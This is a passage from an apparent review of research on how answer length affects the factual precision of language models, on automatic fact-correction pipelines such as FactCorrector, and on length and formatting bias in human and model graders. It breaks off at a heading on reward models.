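A biography of a few hundred words is short for GPT-4o, and other tasks gave worse results. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that long summaries, such as those of 800 words, became less faithful to the source document towards the end. A model has the source document when it writes a summary, so running out of remembered facts doesn't readily explain that decline. In the five-question requests, accuracy fell from 51.3 per cent on the first question to 30.1 per cent on the fifth, and almost all the models did better when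 they got each question separately. The later questions may have been harder, but the comparison with separate questions suggests that small models lose some accuracy when they answer several questions at once.

### Do reliable facts run out?

Zhao and colleagues favour "facts exhaustion" as the explanation. A model can limit a short biography to the facts it is most likely to get right, but a long one also requires details it is less likely to get right.

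They tested this by holding the total length steady and changing how much the model wrote about a topic in one answer. In the single-topic condition, GPT-4o wrote about 400 words on a person's early life and, in a separate answer, about 400 words on the same person's career. In the multiple-topic condition, it also wrote two answers of about 400 words, but each gave 200 words to early life and 200 to career, and the second answer reversed the order of the topics. Both conditions produced about 800 words, half on each topic.

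Precision was 86.02 per cent when answers covered a single topic and 88.27 per cent when they covered multiple topics. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.49 and 85.35 per cent. Across all the topic pairs tested, precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher in the multiple-topic answers, roughly ten times the change from lengthening the early-life section.

The two multiple-topic answers can repeat each other's facts, and BAFE counts a repeated fact twice. This doesn't spoil the test, which compares 200 words per topic with 400 words per topic. Precision depended much more on how many words the model had to write about each topic than on the total length of the text.

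The topic seems to matter even more. If each topic supplied the same number of claims, the figures for the two pairs imply that the 400-word career answers were about seven points more precise than the 400-word answers on personal life. A biography that gets longer by moving from someone's career to their marriage and hobbies would then lose precision even if the model still had plenty to say about the career. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence for exhaustion is indirect, because they could observe what GPT-4o wrote but not what it knew.

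### Earlier findings that seemed to conflict

Before this experiment, the evidence on length was mixed. In 2024, Wei and colleagues noticed that precision declined in longer outputs, though they hadn't aimed to test length systematically. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, studied models that describe images and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. Zhao and colleagues cite them as finding that longer descriptions did not contain more of these errors.

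The two results concern different tasks, and the image study found that false objects clustered near the end of a description. Zhou and colleagues suggested that earlier mistakes and growing uncertainty cause these errors. Another possible cause is that a picture contains a limited number of objects, so a model that has named them all can continue only by guessing. A later study, *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025), found more false objects as descriptions lengthened, but proposed that the underlying cause was the surrounding context rather than length itself.

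### Newer models, rare subjects and web search

Nobody appears to have repeated the biography experiment on a model from 2026. The closest experiment, in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), kept the model and the retrieved passages the same and asked for concise, neutral or verbose answers, 50 of each. The concise answers were more faithful to the passages. The correlation between length and faithfulness was strong on one set of questions (−0.56) but weak enough on the other two to be chance. After a statistical adjustment for length, the verbose answers were more faithful than the concise ones. But the prompts were meant largely to change length, so the adjustment removes part of the effect under study, and the unadjusted result describes the answers readers actually get.

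*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compared two retrieval systems on 13 research questions. One made 316 claims, 31.6 per cent of them supported by a cited source, and the other made 150, 47.3 per cent of them supported. The first system therefore made about twice as many claims but only about 40 per cent more supported ones. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in more than length, and a claim with no citation counted as unsupported even if it was true.

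Searching more is also different from writing more. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), as the number of tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the factual accuracy of cited claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 had already dropped to 46 per cent at 10 calls. The models kept citing relevant pages but reported their contents less accurately. This suggests that too much source material can harm accuracy, whereas a few hundred words of biography written by the model itself did not.

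If the exhaustion account is right, accuracy should fall more steeply with length for rare subjects, since a model has fewer reliable facts to use up. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) has a dataset that could be used to test this. It contains 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, grouped by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Even leading models made errors on these subjects, in answers of about 25 to 30 claims each. But the study didn't vary answer length, so the prediction remains untested. Zhao and colleagues included obscure people among their 183 subjects, but their main figures average over everyone.

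An instruction about length can also change an answer in other ways. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used a prompt that specified both length and structure. With a limit of 256 tokens (roughly 190 words), the hallucination rates of two models trained to follow instructions fell from 83.6 to 12.3 per cent and from 72.8 to 14.8 per cent. The rate for a model without that training hardly changed. The prompt probably altered which claims the models made as well as how many. Zhao and colleagues changed only the number of words their prompt asked for, but a model told to write 500 words might pad its answer, as a person would when writing about a stranger. The results could differ for a question that needs a 500-word answer.

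### Were the added facts wanted?

BAFE does not test relevance, partly because Zhao and colleagues saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, however, found that most of the methods it compared produced filler claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies. For the methods that write long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points, so the removed claims were true more often than the rest. If GPT-4o's longer biographies contained more filler of this kind, precision on the relevant claims fell further than the published figures show.

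True claims that nobody needs also inflate the apparent gain in content. The long biographies had about 4.8 times as many true claims as the short ones, but without a list of what a biography should contain, that ratio doesn't show how much more complete they were. A 100-word biography might already include most of the important facts about a minor judge but very few about a head of state.

*Legal Research Bench* (2026) does have such lists, and it compares answers with expert references that average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer. Models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, but the benchmark's researchers attribute this to the models' ability. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words per answer. The researchers read the answers and found that most of the extra length came from headings,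 undisputed legal points, and background and citation detail that the question didn't require.

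## What happens when an incorrect answer is corrected

Answers also get longer when software corrects their errors, so accuracy and length change together. A corrected answer may score higher than its draft because it is more accurate, because it says more, or both.

### From draft to corrected answer

Most correction pipelines follow the same steps:

1. A language model drafts an answer.
2. A model splits the draft into claims.
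3. The pipeline retrieves evidence for each claim, and a checking model decides whether the evidence supports it, contradicts it or does neither.
4. A model rewrites the answer, using the list of faulty claims and often the evidence.
5. The pipeline checks the new version and repeats the rewrite until it finds no more faults, sees no improvement or reaches a limit on rounds.

Length becomes a factor when a model rewrites the incorrect answer. The flawed answer about the seasons describes Earth's axis as "tilted by 32.5 degrees", and a model could fix that error in four ways.

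| Change | New text | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | "tilted" | The error goes, and so does the detail |
| Replace | "tilted by 23.5 degrees" | True, at the same length |
| Qualify | "tilted by somewhere between 20 and 35 degrees" | True, but longer and vaguer |
| Add | "tilted by 23.5 degrees, about a quarter of a right angle" | True, with an extra claim nobody needs |

The prompt influences how a model corrects an answer. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of self-correction, the revision prompt includes an instruction to add necessary details that the draft left out, so even an accurate draft may get longer. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *MEDICO*, warn that a model may also insert unnecessary information. Their pipeline counts the characters that a rewrite changes and rejects the rewrite if it differs too much from the draft.

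Some pipelines delete any claim they can't verify, so how much text they keep depends on the evidence they use. In the biographies that *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* rechecked, the subject's Wikipedia article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. A pipeline that relied on that article alone could delete more than half of the claims it would have kept using web search.

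### Early methods that kept or cut the text

*RARR* (2022) describes a method that searches for evidence about a finished answer and edits the parts that the evidence contradicts. The method changed only 10 to 20 per cent of the text and kept the original intent more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 40 per cent for two rival methods. It also raised the share of text supported by sources by up to 13 percentage points.

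*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model writes questions about its own draft, answers them without search and then revises the draft. The model's biographies contained fewer facts after checking, so some of the improvement in precision may have come from dropping doubtful claims.

*RE-EX* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared RARR and Chain-of-Verification with its own method, Re-Ex, in which a model explains each error before rewriting. The comparison used 157 GPT-3.5 responses in which annotators had marked 3,194 true facts and 1,692 false ones. When GPT-3.5 did the rewriting, the better version of Re-Ex corrected 52.2 per cent of the false facts, RARR 36.9 per cent and Chain-of-Verification about 36 per cent.

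Kim and colleagues defined correction generously. They counted a false fact as corrected if the new text no longer implied it, even if the text only denied or deleted the fact, so an empty answer would correct every error. One draft gave the actor Lanny Flaherty the wrong date of birth. RARR and Re-Ex supplied the right one, while a version of Chain-of-Verification wrote that he "was not born on December 18, 1949", which would also count as a correction.

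Their other score is the percentage of facts in the drafts that were handled correctly, meaning true facts kept and false ones removed. Leaving every draft unchanged would score about 65.4 per cent, because that share of the facts was already true. With GPT-3.5, RARR scored 63.8 per cent and Chain-of-Verification at most 64.9, both lower than that. Re-Ex reached 71.5 per cent, although the figures imply that it lost almost a fifth of the true facts. The automatic judge may have missed some that were still there. With GPT-4, all three methods scored above 65.4 per cent. Neither score counts facts that a rewrite adds.

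### When correction does more harm than good

Correction can damage true claims as well as repair false ones. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) sets out the balance. Let e be the share of the draft's claims that are wrong, d the share of wrong claims that the checker flags, and r the share of those that the rewrite repairs. Let a be the share of correct claims that the checker flags by mistake, and b the share of those that the rewrite breaks. Then

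> error rate after correction = e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)ab

In a test on molecular formulas, 22 per cent of the claims were wrong. The checker flagged 82 per cent of the wrong claims, and the rewrite corrected 97 per cent of those while damaging almost no correct claims. These rates imply a final error rate of 4.5 per cent, close to the observed rate of about 4 per cent.

If the same pipeline also flagged a tenth of the correct claims and made half of those wrong, it would still cut the error rate from 22 to 8.4 per cent. But in a draft with errors in only 5 per cent of its claims, it would raise the rate to 5.8 per cent. The formula also assumes that the rewrite adds no claims, though many rewrites do.

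### FactCorrector and VELI5

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) measured both precision and the number of claims. Its pipeline estimates how likely each claim is to be true from how several retrieved passages support or contradict the claim and one another. The rewriting model must correct false claims, remove unverified ones, and reflect a comprehensive view of the evidence, even where sources conflict. This last requirement encourages the model both to qualify claims and to add material.

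The VELI5 benchmark, built with the pipeline, contains 17,522 questions, each with an original answer and a correction. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the original answers were the forum's most upvoted replies, and a language model instructed to answer incorrectly generated the other half. FactCorrector then generated the corrections.

Corrections tended to be longer than the originals in both halves. One false answer, 50 words long, said that polarized sunlight would prevent rainbows. The 187-word correction says that a rainbow would still form, but most of it explains how raindrops polarize light, including the angle of reflection and a figure of 94 per cent. The extra text tells readers little about what the rainbow would look like.

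Human annotators checked 30 of the corrections and found that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4 per cent of the false claims but lost 27.7 per cent of the correct ones. The original answers averaged 2.3 false claims and 4.4 correct ones, so FactCorrector fixed roughly 1.6 errors and lost roughly 1.2 correct claims per answer.

In the main experiment, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared five methods on 200 VELI5 answers. In CRITIC, a model repeatedly searches and revises, while RAC checks and corrects each claim against retrieved documents. Two simpler methods prompt the model for a corrected answer, one using its memory and the other using search results about the question. The table gives mean factual precision, with the mean number of claims in brackets.

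| Answer | Llama 3.3 70B | Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 4.0 Small | gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.78 (11) | 0.70 (8) | 0.74 (8) | 0.62 (8) |
| CRITIC | 0.90 (12) | 0.88 (10) | 0.86 (8) | 0.58 (8) |
| RAC | 0.91 (12) | 0.86 (10) | 0.88 (8) | 0.85 (10) |
| Memory prompt | 0.95 (13) | 0.91 (13) | 0.94 (15) | 0.72 (27) |
| Search prompt | 0.96 (18) | 0.91 (13) | 0.86 (11) | 0.79 (16) |
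| FactCorrector | 0.97 (19) | 0.93 (15) | 0.93 (10) | 0.84 (15) |

A more detailed table in the same paper lists FactCorrector's result with gpt-oss-120b as 0.82. Each column uses one model for both correcting and scoring, so the same original answers start with scores from 0.62 to 0.78, depending on the model.

Precision rose in 19 of the 20 combinations and fell in one, CRITIC with gpt-oss-120b, from 0.62 to 0.58. The answers still averaged eight claims, so added length doesn't explain the fall. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that CRITIC often had trouble following its instructions.

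Multiplying precision by the number of claims gives a rough count of the true claims before and after correction. With Mixtral, FactCorrector took an answer from about 5.6 true claims and 2.4 false ones to 14 true and one false. With gpt-oss-120b, the memory prompt also raised precision, but the number of false claims in its answers rose from about three to nearly eight. RAC with Granite reduced false claims from about two to one without making the answers longer.

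The extra claims did little to increase completeness. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues measured it with the method of Dejl and colleagues and reported the change as a percentage of the average of the before and after scores. With gpt-oss-120b, RAC's ten-claim answers and the memory prompt's 27-claim answers both gained 13 per cent, while FactCorrector's 15-claim answers gained 14 per cent. With Mixtral, every method gained 6 or 7 per cent. The published gains don't rule out the possibility that the methods look similar because scores were already near their maximum.

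The precision scores also favor FactCorrector, because it keeps a rewrite only if its own checker gives it a higher precision score, and the same checker produced the scores in the table. Even so, its lead over the search prompt could be due to chance on three of the four models.

Accurate drafts were harder to improve, as the formula predicts. On history questions where Granite rated the original answers at 0.89, FactCorrector raised precision to 0.90, while the four other methods lowered it to between 0.82 and 0.85. On the same questions, the memory prompt with gpt-oss-120b expanded answers from 18 claims to 42 and cut precision from 0.69 to 0.42, a much bigger loss than CRITIC's. In a separate, deliberately difficult test that paired each of 100 true statements with a misleading passage, FactCorrector preserved the meaning of only 60 to 87 statements, depending on which of the four models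 it used.

### When the correction becomes the reference

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe VELI5's corrections as ground truth, so an evaluator might extract a list of reference facts from them and measure other answers' recall against it. A longer correction produces a longer list. If an answer covers k of the n facts on a short list and j of the m facts that a longer list adds, its recall changes from k/n to (k + j)/(n + m), which is lower whenever j/m is less than k/n.

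For example, an answer that covers six of eight facts has a recall of 75 per cent. If the correction adds seven background facts and the answer includes one of them, its recall drops to 47 per cent, although the answer itself has not changed. The recall of a wordier answer that included more of the background would fall less. "A rainbow would still form, but it might look different" answers the question about polarized sunlight but would score badly against the 187-word correction.

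If the list of facts used to measure completeness were taken from the corrected answer, that answer would score 100 per cent, however much of it was padding. The list would omit any true claims that the correction dropped, and would count any errors it left in as facts to recall. To find out whether correction improved completeness, an evaluator therefore needs a list that doesn't come from the corrected answer.

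### What happened to errors in cardiology answers

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) followed individual claims through a correction pipeline. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, in six or seven sentences each. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the claims against the guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims in up to three rounds. Three runs produced 480 drafts, and each draft was corrected under four search set-ups, which gave 1,920 final answers.

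The pipeline removed most of the errors it found. The checker refuted 606 claims on its first pass, and a manual audit confirmed that 284 of them contradicted the guidelines. At the end, 49 genuine errors remained among the claims the checker still refuted. These were in 32 answers, or 1.7 per cent of the total. Masimov and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but that compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Counting claims both times gives a drop of 83 per cent, or almost sixfold.

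Of the 49 remaining errors, 26 were original hallucinations that the pipeline hadn't resolved and 17 were errors that correction had introduced. The other six were new errors or came from a different edition of the guidelines. The checker still refuted another 27 claims in the final answers, but these were correct claims that it had wrongly refuted and the pipeline had rewritten. An evaluator who trusted the checker would have counted 76 errors instead of 49.

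The audit grouped the 606 refuted claims, many of them repeats, into 160 distinct claims. Of these, 59 were hallucinations and 75 were correct claims that the checker had refuted by mistake.

| Outcome | Hallucinations | Correct claims refuted by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
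| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed almost two thirds of the hallucinations. The checker's mistakes caused most of the damage, making 15 correct claims wrong and 17 weaker. A weakened claim may tell a doctor less, but neither precision nor word count would reflect that loss. Masimov and colleagues don't report how long the final answers were.

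The sixfold reduction covers only errors that the checker caught. A physician who reviewed 100 accepted claims, without seeing the models' verdicts, found five wrong. After weighting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2 per cent of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.7 to 6.7. If so, the checker missed about 450 errors among 14,274 accepted claims, more than the 284 it caught, and the reduction in all errors was probably much smaller than sixfold. That estimate is weak, however, because it relies on one physician's judgements.

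### How to separate truth from length

An evaluator would need four versions of a corrected answer to find out whether a grader rewards it for its truth or its length. For a draft with seven true claims and three false ones, the versions might look like this if the correction fixed every error.

| Version | Claims | Errors | Factual precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10 | 3 | 70% |
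| Corrected, at the original length | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| Padded, with the errors left in | 20 | 3 | 85% |
| Corrected and longer | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The two short versions differ only in accuracy, so any difference in their scores comes from the corrections. The original and the padded version contain the same errors, so a higher score for the padded one comes from its length. A grader that gives both long versions the same score hasn't detected the errors.

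The padding should be true but absent from an independent list of required facts, because otherwise it would make the answer more complete. The shortened correction has to keep the repairs and remove only the additions. If some of those additions were on the list, the longer correction should get a higher completeness score, and the list shows how much higher.

Factual precision would fail this test, since padding an answer with true claims raises it. That could have happened with FactCorrector and Mixtral, where answers grew from 8 claims to 15 and precision rose from 0.70 to 0.93. Adding seven true claims would have raised precision to 0.84 without correcting any errors.

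No published study appears to have compared all four versions, or even a corrected answer with a copy shortened to the draft's length. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared originals with corrections but did not fix the length of the corrections. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* varied answer length but did not correct any answers.

The FactCorrector results include, by accident, the closest thing to a length-matched comparison. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote ChatGPT's biographies, which averaged 16 claims, the memory prompt and the search prompt both produced answers averaging 36. The memory prompt lowered precision from 0.56 to 0.33 and raised completeness by 6 per cent, while the search prompt raised precision to 0.79 and completeness by 27 per cent. RAC cut the biographies to 14 claims and raised their completeness by 28 per cent.

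## How people and model graders rate longer answers

People often choose the longer of two answers, and so do many of the language models that grade answers in their place. This makes sense if the longer answer contains more information. A person or model that would choose it even without the extra information has a length bias, which is a preference for longer (or shorter) answers when correctness is the same.

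### What experts and crowdworkers valued

Xu and colleagues collected 260 expert judgements on 140 pairs of answers. Some pairs contained an answer from GPT-3 and a popular Reddit reply, and the rest contained two Reddit replies. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choice in a paragraph.

A rule that always picks the longer answer would have agreed with the experts 68 per cent of the time. None of the ready-made metrics that Xu and colleagues tried did as well, and the best model they trained on human preferences reached only 69 per cent. Experts agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time. The same rule matched between 48 and 61 per cent of the judgements that non-experts had made in two earlier studies, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

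Across fields, the experts also tended to prefer the source with longer answers. In history, the Reddit replies averaged 356 words and GPT-3's answers about 85, and experts preferred the Reddit reply about three quarters of the time. In economics, GPT-3's answers tended to be longer than the human ones, and experts preferred them 90 per cent of the time. But the answers also differed in accuracy, clarity and coverage, and Xu and colleagues didn't vary length separately, so the pattern doesn't show that the experts were rewarding length.

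Xu and colleagues read 100 written explanations of why raters preferred one answer to another, 50 from their own experts and 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers by WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and six of the crowdworkers' explanations. Crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and favoured short, direct answers even when these might be incomplete. The two groups judged different questions, and the difference could be chance, but experts would plausibly find it easier to notice what an answer leaves out.

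Xu and colleagues conclude that completeness and conciseness can conflict. One expert praised an answer about inflation as concise, factual and easy for a beginner to understand, but conceded that there was more to the subject. A crowdworker rejected an answer about austerity as "overly detailed". Both comments are reasonable, but a single overall preference can't show how much completeness the judge gave up for brevity.

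### Preferences from forums and chatbots

*LFQA-HP-1M* has far more data, with 1.3 million comparisons covering about 300,000 questions. It combines votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' replies, with the data that Xu and colleagues released and posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. The forum preferences are inferred from scores rather than direct comparisons. A reply counts as preferred if it was posted later than another reply and still got a higher score.

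The researchers sampled about 5,000 pairs of answers, 70 per cent of them from the forums, and scored each answer on nine qualities. They fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each quality a weight and predicts which answer people preferred. Coherence had the largest weight, at 0.59, followed by completeness at 0.41 and conciseness at 0.17. Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, and relevance had a weight of −0.31. The regression predicted 68 per cent of the preferences, about as many as GPT-4o predicted from reading the answers.

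The weight on completeness is hard to interpret because the scoring prompt mixes coverage with accuracy, and people may have been responding to either. The completeness scores also came from a language model, and the prompt was only about 70 per cent accurate on a set of biomedical questions.

The researchers suggest that relevance had a negative weight because wordy answers scored well on it but people didn't like them. That would be odd, since the grader was instructed to penalize excess information. Alternatively, relevance, coherence and completeness scores may have overlapped so much that the regression couldn't separate their effects. The small weight on factuality doesn't show that people are indifferent to truth, since forum users may not have known which answers were wrong.

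The nine qualities did not include length. Conciseness was measured by lexical density, roughly the share of words that carry content, so a long answer with few wasted words could still score well. This evidence suggests that people like answers that cover the question without filler, so they might choose either the longer or the shorter one.

People can also become too confident in a long answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed participants a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations. Participants judged how likely each answer was to be right without seeing the model's numerical confidence. They tended to overestimate the model's accuracy, especially when the explanations were longer. People judged the answers more accurately when the researchers changed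 the wording to express low, medium or high confidence in line with the model's own.

Those participants rated how likely an answer was to be correct, not how complete it was. But the result matters for any human grader who has no time to check facts, because a long explanation can make a wrong answer more believable.

### Do model graders favour length more than people do?

GPT-4o disagreed with people on 419 of roughly 1,370 test pairs from *LFQA-HP-1M*. It chose the longer answer in 248 of these cases and the shorter one in 171, so overall it chose the longer answer 77 more times than people did, a difference of about six percentage points. The difference was about five points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two for Llama 4 Scout. These gaps are modest, and most of the graders' disagreements with people must have had causes other than a stronger preference for longer answers.

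Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of the same answers. They collected 5,236 answers from seven language models, and people rated 2,079 of them for correctness and informativeness. To score well on informativeness, an answer needed enough relevant information without too much redundancy.

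Metrics that compare an answer with a reference text gave lower scores to longer answers. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share, and BERTScore uses a small language model to compare their meanings. A true and useful sentence that isn't in the reference can lower either score.

Xian and colleagues seem to make conflicting statements about whether length biases model graders. They write in the introduction that these graders show no significant bias from length, but in the conclusion they write that model graders tend to favour longer answers. In the abstract, they also list length among the things that can bias automatic metrics.

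Their detailed results mostly support the conclusion. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by length. On two sets of factual questions, average scores from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly steady as answers got longer, which may be what the introduction refers to. But the lowest scores rose, and Claude 3.5's scores rose with length overall. On ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers, the model graders' scores rose more steeply with length than people's did.

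A steady average can therefore hide a reluctance to give long answers low marks, even when they deserve them. People's scores rose less steeply with length than the models' did, which suggests that the longer answers being better doesn't fully explain the models' higher scores. This is still only a correlation, because Xian and colleagues didn't change the length of any answer. People can also miss useful details when they rate answers.

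On one set of factual questions, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and people's scores rose from 0.42 to 0.55 when the prompt described the criteria in more detail. On the open-ended questions, model graders agreed with people slightly more about informativeness than about correctness. Xian and colleagues suggest that the models have trouble spotting factual errors. If so, they could still rate a long answer full of mistakes as informative.

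### Separating length from information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to work out what a grader rewards when it prefers a longer answer. They studied the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a grader prefers one system's answer to another's, and assumed that the quality a grader perceives has two parts:

> perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

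Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. Hu and colleagues estimated it with conditional entropy, which measures how much varied content an answer contains, given the question.

GPT-4 responded to the 805 requests in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday instructions, under several prompts. It then compared each response with the one it had given without special instructions. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the prompt made no difference.

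The first experiment varied desirability and kept entropy roughly constant. Biased, contradictory, illogical and toxic responses all had win rates well below 50 per cent, while a prompt for sound reasoning raised the win rate above 50 per cent.

In one condition, Hu and colleagues tested length almost by itself by pasting the same response three times in a row, which added no information. Its win rate fell below 50 per cent. Llama 3 70B gave similar results as the grader. The much smaller Llama 3 8B gave the repeated responses a significantly higher win rate, so length alone may raise a weaker grader's ratings more.

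The second experiment varied the amount of information in the responses. Responses won 16.0 per cent of comparisons when the prompt asked for only the most crucial points, and 65.8 per cent when it asked for thorough detail. Hu and colleagues also asked for responses in five length ranges and compared them with the original responses, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Win rate against the originals |
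| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% |

The win rate rose steeply up to about 700 words and then fell slightly. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to information and the fall to a loss of desirability, such as weaker consistency. But entropy doesn't measure whether information is true or useful, so an invented date or a fact nobody asked for adds about as much as a real date. Average entropy rose by only about a quarter from the shortest range to the longest, while the number of words grew more than sixfold. The experiments show that GPT-4 preferred longer responses with more varied content, which isn't quite the same as preferring more informative responses. They also don't test the assumption that quality is the sum of information and desirability.

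### Comparing answers of similar length

Hu and colleagues then built AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval that compares each response with a reference from the same range of length. For example, it compares a 150-word response with a reference of up to 200 words, rather than with the original reference regardless of length. They asked 25 people who worked in or researched technology to judge the same comparisons as GPT-4. The table gives the win rates of GPT-4's responses under three prompts. The "enhanced" prompt asked for rich detail, relevance and logical order.

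| Prompt | People, usual reference | GPT-4, usual reference | People, matched length | GPT-4, matched length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Enhanced | 66.7% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

People disliked the concise responses even more than GPT-4 did, so a preference for longer answers isn't limited to model graders. With the usual references, people's preference for the detailed responses was 11.6 points above an even split. With references of similar length, that lead fell to 6.0 points, and the lead of the enhanced responses also fell by about half. In GPT-4's judgements, the leads fell further, by about two thirds for the detailed responses and three fifths for the enhanced ones. This fits other evidence that model graders give length somewhat more weight than people do.

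GPT-4 could also make mistakes that people did not. For a request to decide whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred a response of hundreds of words, while people chose a much shorter one. When the reference was about as long as the response, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

However, responses of similar length can still contain different amounts of information. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 40-word response could still be compared with a 180-word reference, which may be one reason the concise responses kept losing. The judges were specialists in technology, not in the subjects of all 805 requests, so their preferences may not reflect which responses were correct.

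### Making answers longer without adding facts

A direct test of length bias needs two answers that contain the same facts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 such pairs, with one answer about 2.8 times as long as the other. Soumik expected an unbiased grader to call a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A similar test of formatting compared the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold type.

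| Grader | Longer over shorter | Formatted over plain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Three of the five graders favoured the longer answers. Llama's score of +0.44 means that it chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one in 50 pairs, which is hard to explain by chance. Claude's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs and could easily be chance. Soumik writes in a list of main claims that all five graders leaned towards the shorter answers, but his detailed results contradict this. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer graders may behave differently.

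Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off copy of the longer one. The graders preferred the complete answer in 88 to 100 per cent of these pairs. He takes this as evidence that they respond to more than length, but a grader that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100 per cent. The result is more informative for GPT-4o and Claude, which didn't favour length in the first test but still chose the complete answers in the second. However, they could have done so by noticing that the shorter text broke off abruptly, without weighing what it covered.

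The formatting results suggest another reason why long answers do well. Four of the five graders strongly preferred formatted text to the same content in plain prose, choosing it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version only 57 per cent of the time on average. If longer answers also tend to have more headings and lists, some of the length effect found by a study that only compares scores with length will be due to formatting.

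### When preferring the longer answer is reasonable

Length can be a useful clue for a grader who can't judge the content. Suppose the longer answer is also the more complete one in 70 of 100 pairs. A grader who always chose the longer answer would find the more complete one 70 times, compared with about 50 times by guessing. The 68 per cent match with expert choices suggests that length can sometimes be about that reliable, at least as a guide to overall preference.

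Length is a useful clue to completeness only when longer answers tend to be more complete. If writers learn that long answers are rated higher and start padding weaker ones, the longer answer might be the more complete one in only 50 pairs out of 100, and choosing it would be no better than guessing. Training a model on the grader's scores could have the same effect.

A grader who can judge the content doesn't need length as a clue to completeness. Once a teacher knows that one answer about the seasons covers three of the five required points and another covers all five, the word counts don't help show which is more complete. If length still affects the completeness score, the grader is biased. This is why studies of existing answers, such as those by Xu and colleagues and Xian and colleagues, can't settle whether graders have this bias, while tests using repeated text and Soumik's longer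 answers come much closer.

Two answers with the same facts are equally complete, but one can still be better overall. The longer one may help a beginner by explaining an idea more slowly, so a grader can reasonably prefer it. If the extra length only wastes the reader's time, the grader should prefer the shorter answer instead of calling a tie.

Most of these tests asked for an overall preference, so they don't show how length affects completeness scores. Soumik included a grading prompt with a separate completeness score from 1 to 5, but recorded only the overall verdict. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for responses full of trivial and unrelated details, and the win rate of those responses fell well below 50 per cent. That is some evidence that a capable grader penalizes obvious irrelevance. But the prompt also told GPT-4 to stray from the topic, so the responses may have lost useful content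 too.

No published test from 2026 appears to have measured completeness scores before and after adding false or irrelevant details to the same answer. A simple trial would take two copies of the short answer about the seasons, then add the two distances in miles to one and the false claim that distance makes summers hotter to the other. If the completeness score is sound, both copies would still get 3 out of 5.

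## Length bias in reward models

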